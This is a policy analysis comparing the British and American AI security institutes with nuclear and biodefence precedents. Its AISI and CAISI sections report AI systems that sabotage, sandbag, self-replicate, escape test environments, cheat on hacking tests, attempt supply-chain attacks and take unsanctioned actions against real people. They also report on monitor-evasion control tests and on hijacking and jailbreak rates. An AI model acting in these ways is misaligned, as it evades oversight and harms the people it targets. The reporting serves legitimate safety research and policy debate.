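It's hard to say whether the rules have prevented anything. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 transfers, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. Someone with modest training can also find many of the listed agents in nature. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the rules cover genetic material that can produce a complete listed virus, but not shorter dangerous sequences.

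Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no new biosecurity law in response. It treated bioterrorism as part of the wider problem of infectious disease and relied on safety laws dating back to 1900, one of which required scientists to get a state licence before working with dangerous pathogens. This restraint was easier because Germany had not suffered a real attack, but the case shows that a government can control access to pathogens without putting security officials in charge.

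### Papers per million dollars

Scientists expected the American rules to drive researchers away and leave the work to a few large institutions. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They counted papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations between institutions in published anthrax and Ebola research from before and after the new laws. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list.

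Most of the fears did not come true. The number of papers went up, more scientists entered the field, and more institutions worked together. No small group of institutions came to control access to the research. But researchers who published on select agents left the field faster than before, while those who published on *Klebsiella* did not. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees.

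The clearest change was in cost.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola, and the rules can't explain all of that either. Morse notes that the study did not consider the type of research, and experiments on animals in secure laboratories cost far more than work in a dish. NIAID was also pushing researchers towards vaccines and drugs, which can cost millions of dollars to develop without producing many papers.

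The security rules still added paperwork and delay. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that she had waited about a month for clearance to enter its most secure laboratory in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months of checks before starting to train. Her team had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan, because the sample was in Germany.

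The evidence on whether the laws inhibited collaboration between American and foreign scientists is mixed. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that they had. But the study found that collaboration had grown on Ebola and shrunk only on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. That is odd if the laws were responsible, since they mainly restrict people who handle the live germ. Perhaps the risk of legal trouble made anthrax less attractive to foreign scientists, but the counts can't show their reasons.

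### The attacker inside the laboratory

The strongest criticism of the biodefence programme starts with the source of the letters. According to the Department of Justice, Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) in Maryland, posted them alone. Investigators traced the spores to a flask, RMR-1029, that he had created and looked after, and ruled out everyone else who had access to it. They also found that he had worked suspicious hours in his laboratory just before each mailing, and believed he had feared that his life's work was about to fail. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

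The scientific evidence in this case is weaker than the government made it sound. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask, but noted that the same mutations could have arisen independently in another batch. The review's chair told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was "not as definitive as stated". PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* adds that an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but that nobody ran them. In *Anthrax* (2014), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also criticised the FBI for giving no measure of uncertainty. Neither review judged whether Ivins was guilty. Investigators had already spent years on another former USAMRIID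 scientist, Steven Hatfill, before clearing him.

Even if Ivins was not the attacker, the bacteria almost certainly came from a laboratory. The letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to USAMRIID, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it.

After 2001, dangerous pathogens could be obtained from many more laboratories. According to the Combating Terrorism Center review, the number of people who worked with select agents grew from about 700 before the attacks to more than 14,000 in 2008. If each person posed the same small risk, screening would have to remove 95% of that risk to keep the total at its 2001 level. The real increase may be smaller, because the figure of 700 is an estimate from a time when many laboratories did not have to register. Ivins had joined USAMRIID in 1980, long before the expansion, and the Army had relied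 partly on its scientists to report their own mental health problems.

No one was in charge of the growth in high-containment laboratories. The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight* cites a GAO count of 1,362 laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, in 2008, and no single agency was responsible for their safety. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports a later GAO finding that each agency had built laboratories to suit its own mission and budget, without a common plan.

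With so many people at work, accidents were likely, and laboratories reported 639 releases of select agents between 2004 and 2010. In February 2009 USAMRIID suspended its research on select agents because its inventory was unreliable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. The CDC, which enforced the rules, found that its own bioterrorism laboratories had kept anthrax in unlocked refrigerators and moved live samples in Ziploc bags (*GAO Discovers More Problems at Military Labs Beyond Anthrax Fiasco* (2015)). In 2015 the Defense Department admitted that an Army site in Utah had for years sent out live anthrax that was supposed to be dead.

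None of these accidents caused an epidemic, and nobody has repeated the 2001 attack. Cole thought it "overwrought" to claim that the expansion had made the country less safe overall. That seems fair for the period he reviewed, but a few years without a disaster provide little evidence about a danger that is rare and potentially enormous.

### Vaccines and tests for natural outbreaks

The best argument for biodefence is that doctors later used its products against a natural disease. Smallpox has not occurred naturally since the 1970s, so hardly anyone would have paid for a new vaccine without the fear of an attack. The American government paid for one, partly to protect people whose weak immune systems made the old vaccine dangerous. Sell and Watson list $120 million for scaling up a vaccine based on a weakened virus called MVA among the programmes that served only biodefence. In 2022 mpox,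 a relative of smallpox, spread around the world, and an MVA vaccine became the main protection against it. Americans received more than a million doses, although officials had earlier let millions of others expire.

The first American tests in that outbreak came from the Laboratory Response Network, a group of public-health laboratories that the CDC had organised in 1999 to detect bioterrorism. The network tested more than 120,000 samples for anthrax in the last three months of 2001. The BioShield law of 2004 let regulators authorise unapproved medicines in an emergency, and they used that power to release the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020.

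There was also a lot of waste. BioShield's first contract, for 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine, was worth $877 million and went to VaxGen, a small company that had never made a successful vaccine. The government cancelled it in 2006 after the company missed its deadlines.

### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, investigated whether it could become able to spread easily between people. Each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Kawaoka's version combined H5N1 with a milder human flu virus. The results could help health workers recognise dangerous mutations in viruses from wild birds, but they could also help someone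 start a pandemic.

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of scientists and security specialists, to review both. In 2005 the board had approved the publication of work on the 1918 flu virus, which scientists had reconstructed with the help of biodefence money. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals print the conclusions of the new papers but leave out the methods and mutations.

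The board could only advise. The journals were willing to cooperate if the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them, but no such system existed. Under a presidential directive of 1985, the government was supposed to classify federally funded research if it was too dangerous to share and otherwise leave it open, so biology had no middle option. Nuclear secrecy rules would have covered a comparable result from the start.

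Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization, mostly of flu specialists, favoured publishing in full. The board met again in March to consider revised papers, in which Fouchier made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the members, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his final paper to *Science*. Both papers were out by the end of June.

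The review did some good. The board met behind closed doors, but its recommendations were public, so other scientists could argue with them. The review also gave both teams a reason to explain their work better, and the board changed its advice after hearing new evidence, some of it in a classified briefing. The review's main failure was coming too late. NIH had already paid for the experiments, the viruses existed, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. The select agent rules did not help, because they mostly control who may hold a virus and put few limits on what people may do with it.

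In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review such research before it began and while it was under way, at first for work with 15 agents and toxins. The dispute continued, and NIH stopped funding some such experiments from 2014 to 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered new restrictions. The American Society for Microbiology (2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that NIH had suspended dozens of grants under this order, including some for work the society considered essential to public health.

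### A weapon given up in 1969

Security institutions sometimes give up weapons they already have. The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, but on 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that it would stop. The Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research.

The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of the programme that spring. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent papers to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. He argued that germs were slow and unpredictable weapons, that the United States did not need them because it had nuclear weapons, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee also recommended ending the programme. The Joint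 Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep it.

The scientists had good arguments, but they were also lucky. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah in 1968, apparently from nerve gas, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism from abroad. Nixon could please the critics by giving up a weapon that his generals had never relied on much, whereas Oppenheimer's committee had asked Truman to forgo a bomb that the Air Force badly wanted.

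The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly enlarged its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States lost little by keeping its word, since it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. It also kept its defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, USAMRIID, where Ivins later looked after the flask of anthrax.

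## What the AI institutes have studied, set against the precedents

The nuclear and biological precedents suggest that when security institutions take responsibility for a danger, researchers shift from studying accidents to studying attackers, results become secret, easily measured effects get most of the attention, budgets grow, and outsiders have to correct the mistakes. The work that the British and American AI institutes have published since their renaming only partly fits this pattern. Britain's institute has grown, but it has published nearly as much on loss of control as on misuse. The American institute has published evaluations of Chinese models but kept most of its results on American models private, so outsiders can't tell how good those tests are.

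### Five predictions

| Prediction | Precedent | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work on attackers displaces work on accidents and diffuse social harm | After 2001, grants for bioweapons agents soared while grants for model microbes fell | Institutes do less work on loss of control, accidents or social effects | They keep up this work or expand it |
| Results become secret | RAND's study of bomber bases stayed secret until 1962 | Institutes publish less, or hide findings that would help only defenders | They publish as much as before and withhold only what attackers could use |
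| Easily measured effects get most of the attention | War planners counted blast and left out fire | Institutes neglect dangers for which no good test exists | They pay for research on dangers that nobody can measure yet |
| Money and staff grow | Pentagon money transformed seismology | Growth speeds up under the security remit | Growth stops, or was just as fast before |
| Outsiders correct the mistakes | Scientists' protests made the Atomic Energy Commission correct its claim about detecting the Rainier test | Critics find errors that the institutes missed or hid | The institutes find and report their own errors |

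Britain is a weak test of these predictions. AISI works closely with security agencies, but none is known to control it, so a prediction could fail there simply because no takeover has happened. The United States is a better test because the NSA's director now decides which models need special review, but it also keeps more of the evidence secret.

One subject displaces another only if researchers do less work on the second than before. If the second merely grows more slowly, its share of research falls, but it has not been displaced. After 2001, work unrelated to biodefence took a smaller share of NIAID's budget but received more money than before.

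### AISI's blog before and after the renaming

AISI lists 97 blog posts from February 2024 to late October 2026. It published 25 before its change of name and 72 after. The table groups them by subject, based on each post's title and one-line summary.

| Subject | February 2024 to February 2025 | March to December 2025 | January to October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse: hacking, weapons, crime, and safeguards against them | 2 | 7 | 13 |
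| Loss of control: models that cheat, sabotage, escape or evade oversight | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Effects on people and society | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Everything else: methods, tools, tests of several risks at once, grants, partnerships | 21 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 41 |

Since the renaming, AISI has published 20 posts on misuse and 17 on loss of control, which suggests that concern about attackers has not displaced work on loss of control. The bigger change is within misuse, where nine of the 13 posts from 2026 are mainly about using AI to attack or defend computers, compared with none of the seven from 2025. Models also became much better at hacking in 2026, so an institute with no security remit would probably have written more about it too.

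The count can't show what the renaming changed, because only four of the 25 early posts are about a single kind of risk. In its first year AISI tended to cover several topics in a single post. Its May 2024 update, for example, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, the abilities of AI agents and the strength of safeguards.

A short notice also counts as much as a year's research, and some posts could go in another row. Classifying the posts on cheating, on escaping from a test environment and on what a model can learn about that environment as studies of testing methods would reduce the loss-of-control count from 17 to 14. Above all, the list contains only what AISI chose to publish.

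### Loss of control under the security label

In May 2025, three months after the renaming, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* named six areas of risk. Three involve attackers: cyber misuse, criminal misuse and "dual-use science", or research that could help people make either medicines or weapons. The others are autonomous systems, which covers most of what other researchers call loss of control; human influence; and societal resilience, which was new that year.

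Other teams look for remedies. The control team assumes that a model may already be working against its developers and tries to limit the damage, for instance by having a second model monitor it. To test such defences, the team has built imitations of AI companies' computer systems. In these tests, a model assigned the role of attacker tries to steal secrets or sabotage safety research without the monitor detecting it. The alignment team tries to prevent AI systems from attempting harm at all, and its plans extend to superintelligence in the usual sense.

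AISI is especially worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do or how it would behave. A model could do this by misbehaving very rarely. If it sabotages one task in every 10,000, testers who give it 1,000 tasks have only about a 10% chance of seeing any sabotage, but a company that gives it a million tasks should expect about 100 cases. A model might also behave well until a date when it expects testing to be over, or whenever it recognises a test.

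AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes results from 11 tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and remaining installed. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model was planning to underperform. It found none, although a few models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently.

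The institute also pays for outside research. By February 2026 its Alignment Project had chosen its first 60 projects, and contributions from partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants how to stop AI systems from doing things that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that don't try to do them. The threat here is the AI system itself, with no human enemy involved. Describing loss of control as a security problem may have helped keep it on the institute's agenda after the change of name.

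The work continued in 2026, when AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research and studied when and why they act against their users' intentions. It published a report in May on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and another in December on how monitoring them is already becoming harder.

### Persuasion, companionship and work

AISI's research on social effects has changed more. Its most ambitious study in this area, published in *Science* in December 2025, examined how AI models change people's opinions on political issues. The three experiments involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers measured opinions before and after conversations with the models and compared the changes with those in a control group.

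Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training aimed at persuasion made more difference than size. With that training, small models that anyone can download could rival much bigger ones. The most effective tactic was to fill the conversation with claims presented as fact, but models that used it also made more inaccurate claims.

A separate study suggests that this ability had not yet done much harm in practice. AISI estimated from a survey of nearly 2,500 voters that 13% of the electorate had used a chatbot to look up election topics in the week before the July 2024 general election. It then ran experiments in which some people used a chatbot to learn about political issues and others searched the internet. Both groups became better informed by almost exactly the same amount. AISI noted that other researchers had found more misinformation.

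AISI has also studied emotional dependence on AI. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI in the past year for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, and 4% did so every day. During an outage of a companion chatbot, users filled their online forum with posts, some describing anxiety and lost sleep.

A narrow security agency would probably not have paid for this social research, but the institute has set limits on it. Bias was dropped from its remit in February 2025, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* concentrates on effects closely tied to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". AISI nevertheless published a pilot study in February 2026 of how much AI raises productivity at work, carried out with the government's new Future of Work Unit.

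The agenda also gives security reasons for some of the social research. Studies of human influence can help AISI understand cyberattacks that begin by tricking an employee, and the institute thinks a model that can manipulate people would be harder to control. So in Britain, research on attackers has not displaced research on accidents. The prediction is more accurate about diffuse social harm, because AISI stopped studying bias and seems to find it easier to keep subjects that have some connection with security.

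### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI chose its public subjects quite differently. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- *Ability.* The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in programming and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.
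- *Cost.* One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- *Hijacking.* Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.
- *Jailbreaking.* When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
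- *Propaganda.* DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

The figures on hijacking and jailbreaking are useful to any business choosing a model, and the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as politics. But they don't support everything Lutnick said. AISI has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested, and it concluded that their strength depends mostly on the developer's effort. DeepSeek had evidently put in less, which tells a buyer little about foreign models in general. The claim about cost is based on a single American model. And CAISI looked for the Chinese government's misleading narratives but reported no similar test for any other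 government's.

NIST's news list for the institute has 16 items that clearly date from after the renaming. Five are evaluations of particular models, all Chinese. Two cover DeepSeek models, two cover Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and one covers Kimi K3, which CAISI tested jointly with AISI. Most of the other items concern measurement methods, standards and partnerships. In late 2024, by contrast, the US and UK institutes published joint evaluations of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

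Chinese models are probably not the main subject of CAISI's testing, although this list gives that impression. Most of the 40 or more evaluations it had completed by May 2026 are not on the list, and its testing agreements are with American companies. The list is much better evidence of what the government wants people to know than of how the staff spend their time.

### One word, different agendas

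AISI studied some of the same Chinese models, but it grouped them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and measured how far they were behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Defenders can use the British figure to estimate roughly how long they have. If a company releases a closed model that is dangerously good at hacking in January, criminals may be able to download something similar between May and August, and no company will be able to switch it off. This is true whichever country the open models come from. CAISI, by contrast, mainly asked whether Americans should trust products from a rival country, which fits Lutnick's instruction to assess "adversary AI systems".

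The two institutes also treat political speech differently. British ministers promised that their institute would not look into freedom of speech, and it has studied whether chatbots in general can change people's minds. The American institute has measured censorship and propaganda, but only from China. In Britain, "security" has mostly meant protecting the public from dangerous abilities, whoever built the model, while in the United States it has also meant competing with China.

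The agendas came closer together in the autumn of 2026. In October, three months after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It deals with "control incidents", in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules or security measures by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. The definition expressly excludes actions that an adversary instructed.

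An intelligence agency therefore helped write guidance on a danger that involves no enemy. The ten voluntary practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, shutting down the AI agent, checking that containment works before restarting, and telling the government and the public. The agencies adapted many of them from standard advice on cyberattacks. This is consistent with the September accord, where officials took most interest in loss of control when it resembled a break-in.

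NIST had also held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where "SI" means AI in general, describes the workshop's subject as attacks on AI systems together with harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". So the claim that attention to attackers has displaced attention to accidents does not hold in the United States either, although it seemed right in June 2025, when Lutnick's list left out models acting on their own.

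Diffuse social harm has received less attention. The American institute's first assignment included working on ways to identify AI-generated content and studying known harms. Since the institute was renamed, the item on its news list closest to that work is an agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. NIST said in March 2026 that research under the agreement could help people measure effects on "workforce or productivity", which concerns economic benefits as much as harm.

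### What stays secret

AISI kept most of its results private well before it had "security" in its name. In December 2025, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* said that the institute had shared results mainly within government and with AI companies since its founding in 2023. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was meant to change that. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists transparency and better public understanding among the reasons for publishing it.

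AISI has also published more often since the renaming, about three and a half posts a month compared with two before. It had more staff by then, so the increase doesn't show that it became more open about each piece of work. But in the spring of 2026 it published evaluations of named American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which an institute becoming more secretive would be unlikely to do.

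Most of what AISI withholds is information an attacker might want. Its research agenda gives no details of the work on dual-use science and warns that AISI can't publish all of its methods and aims. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* leaves out the details of high-risk tests. It also combines results without naming the models or companies, which protects developers more than the public. A hospital choosing an AI system can learn from the report that experts took ten minutes to defeat some models' safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat others, but not which models these were.

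In the United States, the reported halt to CAISI's publications in June 2026 was either partial or short. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after the press reported the halt, and CAISI still published an assessment of it. The evaluations of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed that summer. Officials published the guidance on control incidents in October. In November they published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on how to measure the help that AI gives its users.

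The US government still publishes general guidance and findings about Chinese models. It withholds American models' test results, the benchmark for covered frontier models, and the framework for government access to those models. Fear of helping attackers can explain some of this secrecy, but the government has published a detailed account of the weaknesses in a Chinese model that anyone can download, which would also help attackers. This suggests that commerce and rivalry also affect what becomes secret. The prediction of secrecy holds for the most important American results but mostly fails in Britain.

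### What is easy to measure

War planners measured blast and ignored fire partly because they had a good method only for blast. The closest American parallel is the definition of a covered frontier model. It depends on hacking tests, in which a tester can see whether an attack worked. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a model would deceive its developers, and the definition omits deception. But in June 2026 officials also worried more about hacking than about deception, so the focus on hacking can be explained by need, as in seismology, as well as by ease of measurement.

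DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, covers risks that most older tests can miss. Those tests use openly harmful questions, which a model can learn to refuse. DualChem has 600 realistic questions, on subjects such as designing molecules and making chemicals, whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. It measures both whether a model answers correctly and whether it recognises the danger. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

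Scale ran the test on about 30 leading models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model reached about 67%. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. According to FedScoop, models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

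The government picked chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with, so in this case a security priority clearly decided what researchers studied. The results are informative, particularly about poor judgement. But defenders need to know how much a beginner could do with the answers, and a score of 67% doesn't show that. Making a chemical also takes equipment, ingredients and practice.

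Finding out requires experiments with people, which are slower than quizzes. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who could use a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions compared with those who had only the internet. If one person in ten succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would succeed with AI. AISI has tested some of the instructions in a laboratory. The American institute's draft guidance of November 2026 also deals with this kind of measurement.

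Both institutes know that their easiest tests can mislead. NIST wrote that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. In another study, AISI found that models did better when testers let them use more computing power, so a model's score depends partly on the tester's budget.

The clearest evidence against the prediction is AISI's theoretical work on alignment, which produces no scores. One problem it addresses is how people can judge work too complicated for them to check. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. A known flaw is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it. If each extra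 step doubled the time, 30 more steps would multiply it by about a billion.

AISI is looking for conditions under which an honest debater could always answer. It also wants proofs that a system will be honest if its training has fully worked, backed by experiments to check that real training comes close enough. The targeting staff of 1961 left out firestorms because they were unpredictable, whereas AISI is paying for research because there is no reliable way to align very capable AI. The prediction therefore fails for at least part of the British agenda.

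### Money and staff

AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has over 100. This matches the prediction, but the institute was already growing rapidly under its old name, from 23 researchers to more than 30 in three months. Its growth shows no sudden jump like the one in biodefence spending after the anthrax letters.

AISI has also taken on more tasks as it has grown. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before their release and with attracting talented people despite paying less than companies. They worry that AISI will overstretch its staff, and advise it not to become a funder of research. If AISI followed that advice, it would have to find someone else to run the Alignment Project, its largest commitment to external work on loss of control.

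There are no comparable public figures for the American institute. The executive order of June 2026 came with no new money, so there is no sign of a boom like the one in seismology. But the NSA's spending on AI tests is secret and may have grown a great deal.

### Who finds the mistakes

Between late July and late September 2026, AISI, which studies loss of control, disclosed a serious failure in its own testing. During a routine test of hacking ability, it had briefly lost control of AI agents, which took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

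AISI discovered the problem itself. By the end of October, it had described changes to the security of its tests and examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on. AISI also found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

The armed forces handled the disclosure of nuclear accidents differently. Parker Jones's note on the bombs dropped over North Carolina became public 52 years after the crash. AISI took months at most to disclose what its agents had done, although it may have had less choice, since the people and organisations they had targeted could have spoken up.

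AISI also has a team that looks for errors in the institute's own tests by questioning the methods and claims behind them. Harold Knapp did similar work at the Atomic Energy Commission when he studied iodine in milk, but the safety staff resisted him. AISI, by contrast, has published its team's criticisms of common testing methods. It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests. Institutes in other countries and independent researchers use Inspect too, which makes it easier for them to repeat AISI's work and find what it missed.

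American testing has fewer such protections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains an error, no qualified outsider could notice it. The federation, founded in 1945 by Manhattan Project scientists, wants the assessments checked by research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

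One of its candidates is the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Knapp was working when he answered the Commission's objections to his study of milk. His case suggests that someone who has a clearance but works outside a security agency can correct it. RAND's researchers met both conditions, but P.M.S. Blackett still couldn't read their study of bomber bases.

No outsider has yet publicly corrected a mistake in the classified American tests. That could mean the tests are sound, or that no critic has seen them. The benchmark was also only a few months old in December 2026, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had been testing bombs in Nevada for about a dozen years before critics publicly corrected its mistakes.

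## Where AI resembles nuclear technology and where it does not

The fourth premise is that AI is similar enough to nuclear and biological technology for security ownership to have similar effects. In the nuclear case, the state owned the technology, could keep much of it secret, decided which experts had access and thought mainly about enemies. AI differs on all of these points, though the difference in secrecy is smaller because AI companies keep secrets too.

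### Forty-three attempts at the comparison

Many researchers have looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works in English, found by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web. The works cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules.

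The works mostly agree on the similarities. Both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, affect the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. The works also agree on many of the differences. AI is software, it changes faster than nuclear technology, private companies lead its development, and inspectors would find it harder to monitor. No event involving AI has persuaded governments of the danger as Hiroshima did with nuclear weapons.

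Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, thinks critics who list these differences misunderstand what the analogy is for. Few of the works that use it simply copy a nuclear policy. Some borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they based MAIM on nuclear deterrence. Some collect warnings from nuclear history. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that ideas about AI would leak even under wartime security. Rivals would then be close behind, so a country that postponed safety research until just before it built powerful AI would have little time for it. Other works use history to make bold proposals respectable, on the reasoning that if Bohr could ask Roosevelt and Churchill to consider international control of the bomb, a world monopoly on AI chips is at least worth discussing.

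This is a good defence of nuclear history as a source of ideas, but it doesn't support the fourth premise, which is a prediction. A warning can be useful even if the two cases differ, but a prediction needs the same causes to be at work in both. The review's selection also favours the analogy. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so works concluding that nuclear history holds no lessons for it would rarely have qualified. None of the review's four subjects covers how new owners change research.

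### A supplier with conditions

During the Second World War the US Army owned the bomb factories and the bombs. Joseph Rotblat could leave Los Alamos for reasons of conscience, but he could not set conditions on how the government used his work. In 2026 Anthropic tried to set such conditions on the government's use of its model, Claude.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under terms that prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. Despite these limits, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the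 Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had not kept up with AI, which could combine records that the government may buy without a warrant into a full picture of anyone's life (Amodei, 2026). He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that current models were not reliable enough. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the armed forces. He threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security,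 while the second implied that its product was essential.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued mainly that it could not trust a company that had been so hostile in the press. A month later an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under another law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic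 PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in mid-November. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute resembles the Oppenheimer case in that the government treated disagreement as a reason for distrust, but the consequences were very different. Without his clearance, Oppenheimer could no longer see the classified data. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but it kept its models, researchers and computers, and could still choose what to study. The government was even discussing work with the company on Mythos while the lawsuits continued.

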